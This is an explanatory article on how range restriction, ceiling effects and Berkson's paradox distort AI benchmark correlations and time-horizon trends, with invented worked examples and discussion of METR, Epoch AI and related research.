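# Range restriction, ceiling effects and Berkson's paradox in AI capability evaluation

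## Capability tests and three ways a sample can mislead

Range restriction, ceiling effects and Berkson's paradox are statistical distortions that can lead people to draw wrong conclusions from correct data. Psychologists found them in school and job tests, and medical statisticians found them in hospital records, long before anyone tested a language model. They matter in AI because companies, researchers and governments use test scores to decide which systems are more capable, what work they could do and how much danger they pose.

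A capability evaluation is an attempt to find out what an AI system can do. Most evaluations rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems and a program that checks each answer. A model is a trained AI system, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given date, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next.

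Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A value of 1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically, and a value of 0 that the two rankings are unrelated. The subject of the tests made little difference, with a median of 0.79 for two tests of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found positive correlations in all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks.

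Yet the agreement depends on which models are compared. One of Epoch AI's examples is a test from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The test's results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test will rank models that far apart in much the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and Epoch AI thinks benchmarks might rank some models differently within so short a window. So two tests can rank the models of the past six years in nearly the same order but rank this year's best five differently, even if neither test is flawed.

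### What evaluators do with the scores

The simplest use of capability tests is to rank AI models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* opens with the example of Google's Gemini 3 announcement, which had a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model led the field. Many such tables are hard to take in at once, so Epoch AI also publishes a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate from overlapping results how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, with no upper limit. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI and still be very good in its own field.

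People also want scores to predict what a model will do in real work, and a percentage does little to help with that. A manager who hears that a model solved 70% of a coding benchmark still does not know which jobs to give it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a measure in units of human working time, which anyone can picture.

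Their measure is the 50% time horizon. Skilled professionals first attempt each task against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length; where reliable times are lacking, an expert estimates one. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes eight hours. The AI model then attempts the same tasks, several times each, and every run counts as a success or a failure. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer. To describe the decline, METR fits a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve between 1 and 0:

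P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, at around 110 minutes.

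The number describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can keep working. AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate applies to tasks of that length as a group, and the model doesn't have an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

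Evaluators also use capability test results to judge risk. Kwa and colleagues note that many frontier developers have committed to choosing safety measures based on what tests show their models can do. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. This result was on trend, which was part of METR's case for calling the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. Outside evaluators sometimes see much more than scores. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its own research, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Outside readers therefore have to rely on public measurements, but METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*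 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks far longer and more open-ended than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Six invented models

In an example small enough to check by hand, six imaginary models take a coding test and a maths test, each scored out of 100.

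| Model | Coding | Maths | Maths, with a cap at 90 | Coding + maths (no cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 24 | 24 | 46 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| C | 62 | 99 | 90 | 161 |
| D | 78 | 74 | 74 | 152 |
| E | 90 | 72 | 72 | 162 |
| F | 92 | 93 | 90 | 185 |

Here, these six are the target population, the full set of models an evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. A sample is the part of that population the evaluator looks at.

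The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out a set of scores is. The coding scores average 64, and model A is 42 points below that average while model F is 28 above it. Squaring each of the six distances from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives an SD of 25.8 points. The SD for maths is 26.9.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. For each model, multiply its distance from the coding average by its distance from the maths average, counting distances below the average as negative. Then average the six products and divide by the two standard deviations:

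*r* = 557.7 / (25.8 × 26.9) = 0.80

The result always lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when models that score above average on one test tend to score above average on the other, and negative when they tend to score below average on the other. Epoch AI's rank correlation applies the same calculation to the models' ranks (first, second, third) instead of their scores.

The regression slope is the number of maths points gained per coding point along the straight line that best fits the six models. Dividing the same 557.7 by the square of the coding SD gives a slope of 0.84. The slope can be steep even when the correlation is weak, because the models may scatter widely around the line.

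If the evaluator looks only at the three best coders, D, E and F, the correlation drops from 0.80 to 0.54. The slope hardly changes (0.83 instead of 0.84), so an extra coding point still predicts about the same increase in maths. The correlation drops because the coding scores are less spread out, with an SD of 6.2 points instead of 25.8. Across all six models, coding scores span 70 points, which corresponds to 59 points of maths, far more than most models' distance from the line. Among D, E and F the span is only 14 points, which corresponds to about 12 in maths. Model E lies 17 points below the line for the full population, which is enough for the two tests to rank D and E in opposite orders.

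This is range restriction: the sample varies less than the target population on some variable, which usually weakens correlations with that variable. It is also the most obvious explanation for the puzzle about this year's best five. Three models are far too few to estimate anything, and the slope holds steady here only because the example is built to show the mechanism clearly. But real comparisons are not always much larger. For example, Epoch AI accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common.

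With all six models included again, a ceiling effect would arise if ten of the hundred maths questions had faulty answer keys. The highest possible score would be 90, and anything better would be recorded as 90. Models C and F would get the same mark, hiding C's six-point lead even though C is as good at maths as before. An evaluator could not rely on the correlation to reveal the problem, because it would rise from 0.80 to 0.85. C's 99 was the score farthest from the line, and the cap brings it closer.

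A ceiling effect occurs when differences in ability stop showing because scores are close to the maximum. A floor effect is the same problem at the other end, as when every model gets zero on a test that is too hard. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when the top models score so near its ceiling that the scores can no longer distinguish them. Time horizons can have ceiling effects too, even though hours have no upper limit, because any set of tasks has a longest one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

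Berkson's paradox comes from a different kind of selection. Suppose a website lists only models whose two scores add up to at least 160. In the full population, better coders tend to be better at maths too, but among the three models that qualify, C, E and F, the correlation is −0.63. A visitor would naturally conclude that developers have to give up some maths ability to get good coding. The entry rule creates this apparent trade-off because a model with a lower score in one skill needs a higher score in the other. A model with 62 in coding needs at least 98 in maths to be listed, while one with 90 in coding needs only 70. The rule excludes D, which is respectable at both but totals 152, and A and B, which are weak at both and fall far short. Without A and B, the visitor loses most of the evidence that the two skills are positively correlated.

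More generally, Berkson's paradox occurs when two qualities become negatively related, or less positively related, in a sample selected on a result that both influence. Here that result is the sum of the scores. In the case Joseph Berkson described in 1946, it was admission to hospital. Patients without diabetes must have been admitted for some other reason, so conditions such as gallbladder inflammation are more common among them than among the general public. Someone who studied only hospital records could conclude that diabetes protects the gallbladder.

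Range restriction removes variation by leaving out the models that would have supplied it. With a ceiling effect, every model is still in the sample, but the scores no longer reflect real differences between them. Berkson's paradox can make a sample show a relation that the full population lacks. More data of the same kind will not correct any of these distortions. A thousand more models from the top of the coding table would still be a narrow group, and a thousand more above the website's threshold would make the false trade-off look more certain.

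These three effects also occur together. "This year's best five" usually means the five best models on some combined scale such as the ECI. Choosing them that way narrows the range of ability and also selects on something close to a sum of scores. If one of the tests is nearly saturated, the same five models are also subject to a ceiling effect. An evaluator who then finds that two tests rank the five differently cannot tell from those ten scores alone whether the models really have different strengths.

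## Three views on how far capability scores can be trusted

Evaluators broadly agree that narrow samples, ceilings and selection distort capability scores, but disagree about how much this matters. Some trust long trends, because the error in any one score looks small beside six years of progress. Others treat these distortions as ordinary measurement problems and would use a statistical model to estimate the abilities behind the scores. Sceptics reply that no statistical model can recover what the tests never sampled, so evaluators need other kinds of evidence.

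The same organisation often supplies arguments for more than one of these positions. METR publishes the best-known trend in the field, and its staff have written some of the strongest warnings about it. Epoch AI ranks models on the ECI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on Epoch AI's everyday tasks, including the top two on the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

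### Trusting the long trend

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's time-horizon paper, wrote a METR note in January 2026 about the ways people misread it. Kwa concedes that the estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. But Kwa thinks the paper was right about the long-run trend, in which the horizon of the best models doubled every six or seven months.

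The defence depends on how widely the tasks vary. The longest take people roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. Suppose that METR gets the lengths wrong in a regular way:

measured length = *c* × (true length)^*a*

The constant *c* is an error in level. If METR had timed only the fastest engineers, for example, every task might have come out shorter by the same factor. The choice of average has a similar effect. Kwa mentions that using an arithmetic mean of the human times, instead of METR's geometric mean, would raise the averages by about 25%. Every model's horizon would then rise by about a quarter, so the ratio between any two horizons and the doubling time would stay the same.

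The exponent *a* represents an error that changes with task length. When the true horizon doubles, the measured horizon grows by a factor of 2^*a*, which is less than 2 if *a* is below 1. The measured doubling time is therefore the true doubling time divided by *a*. If *a* is 0.9, a true doubling time of 4 months is measured as 4 / 0.9, or about 4.4 months.

With an exponent of 0.9, a 10,000-fold range of task lengths would shrink to about 4,000-fold, so the longest tasks would appear 2.5 times too short compared with the shortest. The doubling time would be off by only 11%, because the error is spread over more than thirteen doublings of task length. If the tasks spanned only a factor of 10, the same 2.5-fold error would mean *a* = 0.6, and the true doubling time of 4 months would appear to be 6.7 months. A wide range of tasks limits the error in the slope here, much as a wide range of models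 kept the correlation high in the invented example.

Errors in level also do limited harm to forecasts. If METR overstates every time horizon by a factor of two, models will reach each milestone one doubling later than the chart implies. At the long-run pace, that is a delay of six or seven months, which is small in a forecast that runs to 2030.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the argument directly. METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exactly known, although many of the times are rough. ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through to the final results and tried several variations. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

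ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them sooner. If it did, hard tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, which amounts to an *a* below 1.

In the METR note, Kwa raises a related worry and credits it to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human baseline (a timed attempt by a person), so their lengths are estimates. The formula above assumes an error spread evenly from the shortest tasks to the longest, but an error in these estimates would fall at the long end of the range, where only the newest models are working.

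The difference matters a great deal for claims about recent progress. Suppose that horizons actually doubled every 4 months during 2025, or three times in the year, while the estimated task lengths drifted from accurate to twice the true length over the range that models crossed. METR would then see four doublings and report a doubling time of 3 months. One false doubling would hardly affect the trend since 2019. Kwa thinks GPT-2's horizon could be anywhere from half a second to 3 seconds without much effect on that trend. Depending on where in that range it started, the horizon doubled 12 to 15 times between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. The argument therefore supports the long-run slope far better than it supports any claim that progress has sped up in the past year.

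METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and estimated new horizons for 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. Yet the essay *METR Time Horizons* treats a much faster trend as the main news from the update, with growth of about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024. The recent slope can change a lot even when each model's estimate stays within its error bars, because the slope depends on only a few models and a short stretch of time.

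Even a well-measured trend can change. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours for the best model at the end of the year, and raised the forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By early March, after the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

### Modelling the abilities behind the scores

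Psychologists have the same trouble with traits such as openness to experience. They cannot observe the trait directly, and any single survey question measures it badly. So they ask many questions and use a statistical model to infer a latent ability or trait, an unobserved quantity that would explain the pattern in the answers. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure.

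If maths benchmarks have construct validity, their scores should correlate with one another, since they are all meant to measure the same ability. They should correlate less with scores on, say, a geography quiz. If every test correlated equally well with every other, the scores would show only that some models do better on tests in general, and would give no reason to believe in a separate mathematical ability.

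Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that a model of AI scores has to keep three things apart. Scale is the size of the AI model, counted in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Capability is what evaluators want to know about. Measurement error covers everything peculiar to one test, such as a wrong answer key or a confusing instruction. Psychologists' models leave out scale, because people have nothing like it. The computer scientists' methods that Kearns examines make no room for measurement error, so a quirk of one benchmark can pass for ability. Kearns combines the two approaches. In simplified form:

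capability = *w* × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × capability + error

The remainder lets two models of the same size differ in capability, and the loading measures how strongly a test depends on that capability. The full version has five capabilities and relates capability to score by an S-shaped curve.

Kearns fitted the model to 4,395 AI systems from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The systems ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Their scores came from 19 sets of questions in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, on subjects such as sarcasm, logical deduction and shapes described in code. The rank correlation between two sets averaged 0.64, and fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each system's size. Differences in size therefore accounted for some of the agreement between tests, but a good part of it remained.

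A statistical model commonly used in psychology, fitted to the same scores, produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the tests had in common. Other researchers had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns thinks it is mostly a stand-in for the size of the AI models, which accounts for about 47% of the differences in it. Kearns's own statistical model replaces the dominant factor with three large ones, which explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The largest relates most to counting and simple parsing, the second to sarcasm and everyday cause and effect, and the third to keeping track of many steps.

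The results support this explanation less well than Kearns suggests. The new model adds size to the conventional one and also replaces its straight line with the S-shaped curve. Kearns fitted a version with the curve but without size, and its factors split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with little contribution from size.

The curve matters because it stretches the ends of the scale. On a standard curve of this type, with no allowance for guessing, a rise from 90% to 95% represents nearly four times as much ability as a rise from 50% to 55%. This is a reasonable way to allow for a ceiling, but the choice of how to treat very high and very low scores can then determine whether the same data appear to contain one main ability or three.

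Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict the scores of stronger models from the results of weaker ones, which is close to the problem evaluators face. For each of the 19 sets of questions, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to scores on the remaining set, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the best existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The improvement over the existing method could easily be chance (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single set of questions.

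Nguyen and Fithian similarly treated the difficulty of each task in METR's data for an AI model as a latent quantity, and estimated how it rises with the time people need. Difficulty rises steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

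They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes it harder to read that growth as a steady gain in ability, since the flat stretch alone contains almost four doublings. The result also shows the value of modelling, because it came from data METR had already collected and anyone can check it against results left out of the fit.

Modelling still needs data from a suitable sample. Kearns points out that companies may release only the systems that did well in internal tests. A model fitted to released systems contains no direct information about the rejected ones, however carefully the modeller separates size, capability and error.

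### What the tests never sampled

In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability even when the scoring is accurate. A score on one set of tasks is evidence about performance on other tasks only if the tasks are alike in relevant ways, and Fodor finds that benchmark designers seldom show this. They tend to assume that a task that requires insight from a person must also require it from a language model.

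Training makes the assumption riskier, because developers compete for high scores and benchmark questions end up in training data. Fodor cites SciEval, a science benchmark that can generate new questions. GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the public physics questions but only 26% of the newly generated ones. METR's tasks may have a milder version of the problem. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions, though it is unclear how many of those METR used in its trend.

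Fodor's most telling case involves BERT, an early language model. Researchers trained it on logic problems generated by one procedure, and it solved new problems from that procedure almost perfectly. They then used a different procedure to draw problems from the same set of possibilities. People could see no overall difference between the two batches, but BERT's accuracy dropped, falling close to chance on the harder problems. It had learned statistical patterns that the first procedure left in the problems. Nobody could have found this by analysing the first set of scores, which were nearly all perfect.

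Fodor wrote in February 2025 and relied mostly on evidence from GPT-4 and older systems, which is a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. Fodor also doubted that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, would generalise much better, but hardly anyone had tested them independently at the time. The point about sampling holds however good the models are. If anything, it matters more when scores are high, because a near-perfect score leaves evaluators fewer mistakes to learn from.

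Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, accepts that scores usually put models in roughly the right order, but denies that they show how far apart the models are. Measuring those distances would take an interval scale, where every unit means the same amount, like degrees on a thermometer. A student who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but the scores don't show that the student is 50% better.

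By the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, that one update would have added 426 minutes, more than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same update is a gain of 1.3 doublings, which sounds much more ordinary. Lewis suspects that the logarithmic scale is closer to the truth, because the time people need tends to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, but doesn't think the data can settle the matter.

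Latent-ability models do not settle the question either, because the modeller chooses the curve that turns scores into ability. Lewis cites a comparison from Epoch AI's work on its index, in which an S-shaped curve and a straight line with its ends cut off fitted the scores about equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868). Five points near the top represent nearly four times as much ability as five in the middle on the S-shaped curve, but the same amount on the straight line. Lewis rightly considers this a fairly small problem for the broad shape of the index, but it is a larger one for anyone measuring the gap between two leading models.

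Lewis worries more that benchmarks change along with the models. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both show progress speeding up in 2024, but their agreement may be weaker evidence than it would normally be. Around the same time, benchmark designers began to publish many more tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were releasing reasoning models suited to them. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate stronger from weaker models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones.

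METR's tasks have a similar division. The easiest quarter are mostly single steps in software work, and most of the rest need a series of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If the model succeeds on 90% of single steps, it will finish the whole task 35% of the time (0.9^10). If it improves to 95%, it will finish 60% of the time. The same improvement adds 5 points on single-step tasks and 25 on ten-step tasks. Steady improvement could therefore look like acceleration as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and METR's trend does bend upwards at about that point.

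So the two measures may agree because they share a flaw. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since a real speed-up that the newer tests measured correctly would look much the same. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no switch between tests, shows no speed-up in 2024, which fits Lewis's explanation but is only one case. Two indices that both switched to reasoning tests in the same period should be treated as weaker evidence than two independent measurements.

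Sceptics want evidence that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad, because what people will pay for a better model shows what it is worth to them. But these measures are slow and noisy. While horizons rose from about 1 hour to 5 in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers gave results ranging from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain.

Controlled experiments, another option, can measure how much one model helps a person compared with another, which benchmark scores don't show. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked every participant to speed up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model, and randomly assigned each person Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in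 eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

People can also judge work that no program can score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

None of this solves the sampling problem. The uplift pilot used one task, which is a far narrower sample of research than METR's 228 tasks are of software work. But it measures something closer to what people want to know, so drawing a conclusion from the result requires fewer assumptions. It also takes eight hours of skilled labour from every participant, and no evaluator can repeat that for each new model and each kind of work.

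### Where the views part

When two tests rank this year's best models differently, the cause may be noise, a sample too narrow to show the usual agreement, or real differences in what the models are good at. When scores cluster near the maximum, a better statistical model may still be able to tell the top systems apart, or the test may need harder tasks. Analysing only successful attempts does little harm to a trend if it affects short and long tasks equally, but it could mislead badly if it affects long tasks more. Two skills may appear to trade off because training for one weakens the other, or only because of how someone chose the models to compare. People who accept that a score is accurate can still disagree about how much they can infer from it about a model's ability to do a day's work or its dangerous capabilities.

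## Why benchmarks agree across all models and less among the best

Sampling models from a narrow range of ability weakens the correlation between two tests by an amount evaluators can calculate. So when two tests rank the best models differently, evaluators can first check whether the correlation is weaker than the narrow range alone would make it.

### What selection does to a correlation

Call the two tests X and Y, and measure both in standard deviations from the average of the target population. In these units, the best straight line for predicting Y from X has a slope equal to the population correlation, ρ:

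Y = ρX + *e*

Here *e* is the scatter, the part of a model's score on Y that X does not predict. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so Y has a variance of 1. The line accounts for ρ² of that, so the scatter has a variance of 1 − ρ².

Suppose an evaluator keeps only the models with the highest scores on X, and the standard deviation of X falls from 1 to *u*, the spread ratio. A model with a given score on X still has the same expected score on Y, so the line stays where it was, and the scatter around it stays the same size. Among the selected models, Y therefore has a variance of ρ²*u*² + 1 − ρ², and only the first part has shrunk. The average product of the distances from the two averages is now ρ*u*². Dividing that by both standard deviations gives the correlation in the sample:

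*r* = ρ*u* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²)

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. With ρ = 0.73 and a spread ratio of 0.4, the formula gives 0.292 / 0.743, so the correlation falls to 0.39. (The formula is for ordinary correlations, but for bell-shaped data a rank correlation of 0.73 corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.75.) A spread ratio of 0.4 is not extreme. If scores follow a bell curve, keeping only the top tenth of models gives a ratio of 0.41, and keeping the top half gives 0.60.

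| Spread ratio (*u*) | Sample correlation if ρ = 0.73 | Sample correlation if ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The slope in the selected sample is ρ*u*² divided by *u*², the variance of X, so it equals ρ for any value of *u*. A correlation of 0.39 among the leading models is therefore not evidence that the test has stopped working for them.

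The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line and that the scatter around it is the same size everywhere. In the six invented models, the scatter is uneven. Their correlation was 0.80, and keeping the three best coders gave a spread ratio of 0.24, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.31, but the actual figure was 0.54. The typical distance from the best line was 16 points for all six models but only 8 for those three, mainly because the selection left out model C, with its unusual score of 99 in maths. The formula also assumes that the evaluator selected on X. A sample chosen by something else, such as price or release date, needs a different formula.

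The British statistician Karl Pearson worked out the mathematics in 1903 to study how natural selection changes the correlations between parts of the body. Psychologists needed the same mathematics for selecting people. DuBois and Thorndike helped select American aircrew in the Second World War, and psychologists still call selection on the test itself Thorndike's Case 2. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives the example of Austrian medical schools, which admit students by entrance examination alone. The schools know every applicant's examination score but see only the admitted students' performance at medical school.

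The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranked the people who had passed it. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, researchers still make this mistake, and the low correlations they report lead people to think that admissions tests are of little use. In *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers*, a study of a test for army cyber specialists, only 27 conscripts finished the training. The army had already selected them for high scores on a general ability test and then on the cyber test itself. Someone comparing the year's five best AI models has much the same problem, with even fewer cases.

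### When the sample is too wide

Epoch AI compared 15 or 17 benchmarks (its page gives both counts). It used rank correlations because saturation makes the relationship between scores nonlinear. The benchmarks also correlated with the ECI, with a median of 0.90 and a range from 0.46 to 0.96. High correlations were to be expected because the benchmarks are inputs to the index.

Epoch AI warns that its correlations rest on few observations, which are subject to selection. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of a rank correlation as about 0.27 for fifteen models when the true correlation is near zero. The same calculation gives 0.5 for five shared models, so two unrelated tests could easily show a correlation of 0.5 by chance. The paper follows the advice of Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models. An earlier version of their work, *Do These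 LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024), pointed out that researchers have no standard procedure for testing whether benchmarks agree. A median over more than a hundred pairs is steadier than any single pair, but many of the pairs share the same models, so chance errors cancel out less than they would across that many independent pairs.

Epoch AI also warns that a wide span of release dates raises correlations. A high correlation across all models since 2019 is useful to someone who wants to know whether AI has improved across the board, but that sample is too wide for someone choosing between two models released last month. The formula can also be used to calculate the effect of widening the sample. If the correlation among current models is 0.39, adding older models until the spread is 2.5 times as large brings it back to 0.73. Both figures describe the same line with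 the same scatter, so the right one to use depends on which models the question is about.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a correlation between two benchmarks that changed sign depending on which models were sampled. Across 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about stories) had a rank correlation of about +0.5. Among 188 better-known models with more detailed results, it was −0.64. The paper attributes most of the reversal to a different mix of model sizes. It advises someone moving from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one to expect gains on both tests, and someone choosing among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect a model that is good at one to be worse at the other.

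Range restriction can't fully explain the negative correlation, because selecting on one test can shrink a correlation almost to zero, but in the formula *r* always has the same sign as ρ. Size can't fully explain it either, since the correlation among the 188 models was still −0.63 after allowing for size. Something else about how those models ended up in the smaller sample, or how developers trained them, must have made higher scores on one test go with lower scores on the other.

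### One ability or several

Principal component analysis summarises many scores with a few numbers. It first finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation among models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

When Epoch AI did this with the data behind the ECI, the first component held about half the variation. Its weights on the main benchmarks were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it works much like an average and is easy to interpret as general capability. To find out which of the other components were real, Epoch AI compared their sizes with those from random data of the same shape. The second was borderline and the rest looked like noise.

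The second component has high weights on tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The analyst at Epoch AI described this pattern as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps maths, and a colleague said it matched Claude. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

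Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, so any progress improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each has to be improved separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities. AlphaGo fits the contingent explanation, since it was superhuman at go and could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep one, since they trained mostly on ordinary web text and still beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

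Scores pooled across many years would look nearly the same in both worlds, so the size of the first component can't show which one we are in. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although such training could still help with other tasks. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that nobody had trained for. If its scores still followed the general component, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which benchmarks would count as unusual.

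The method may also have hidden some specialisation. Many models had no score on many of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. A score filled in this way cannot reflect a strength that those five models lack.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks and found only 23% of the possible results. Two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation on benchmarks that the models shared. A method built on this finding predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points and put 92% of model pairs in the right order, allowing a margin of five points. That is accurate enough to show roughly where a model stands. But leading models are often less than five points apart, and a method with an error of that size can't reliably put them in order.

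### Are the best models growing apart?

If developers have begun to specialise, benchmarks should agree less among recent models than among older ones. Krakauer looked for this by dividing releases into four periods and comparing them on four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH and HumanEval (short programming problems).

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
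|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets this as a general factor that strengthened and then weakened. Until early 2024, the laboratories all relied on larger models and more data, so every skill improved together. Their methods then began to diverge as they introduced reasoning models, tools and special training for code.

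The last two columns are almost the same measurement. If every pair of four tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is exactly (1 + 3*r*)/4. That gives 92% for a correlation of 0.90 and 80% for 0.73, as in the table. So the fall in the share adds little information beyond the fall in the correlations.

Range restriction is the obvious alternative explanation. According to the formula, it would account for the whole decline from 0.90 to 0.43 if the spread ratio *u* were 0.23, meaning that the last four models varied less than a quarter as much in general ability as the eight from 2023 and early 2024. That seems unlikely, since even the top 1% of a bell curve has a spread ratio of 0.31.

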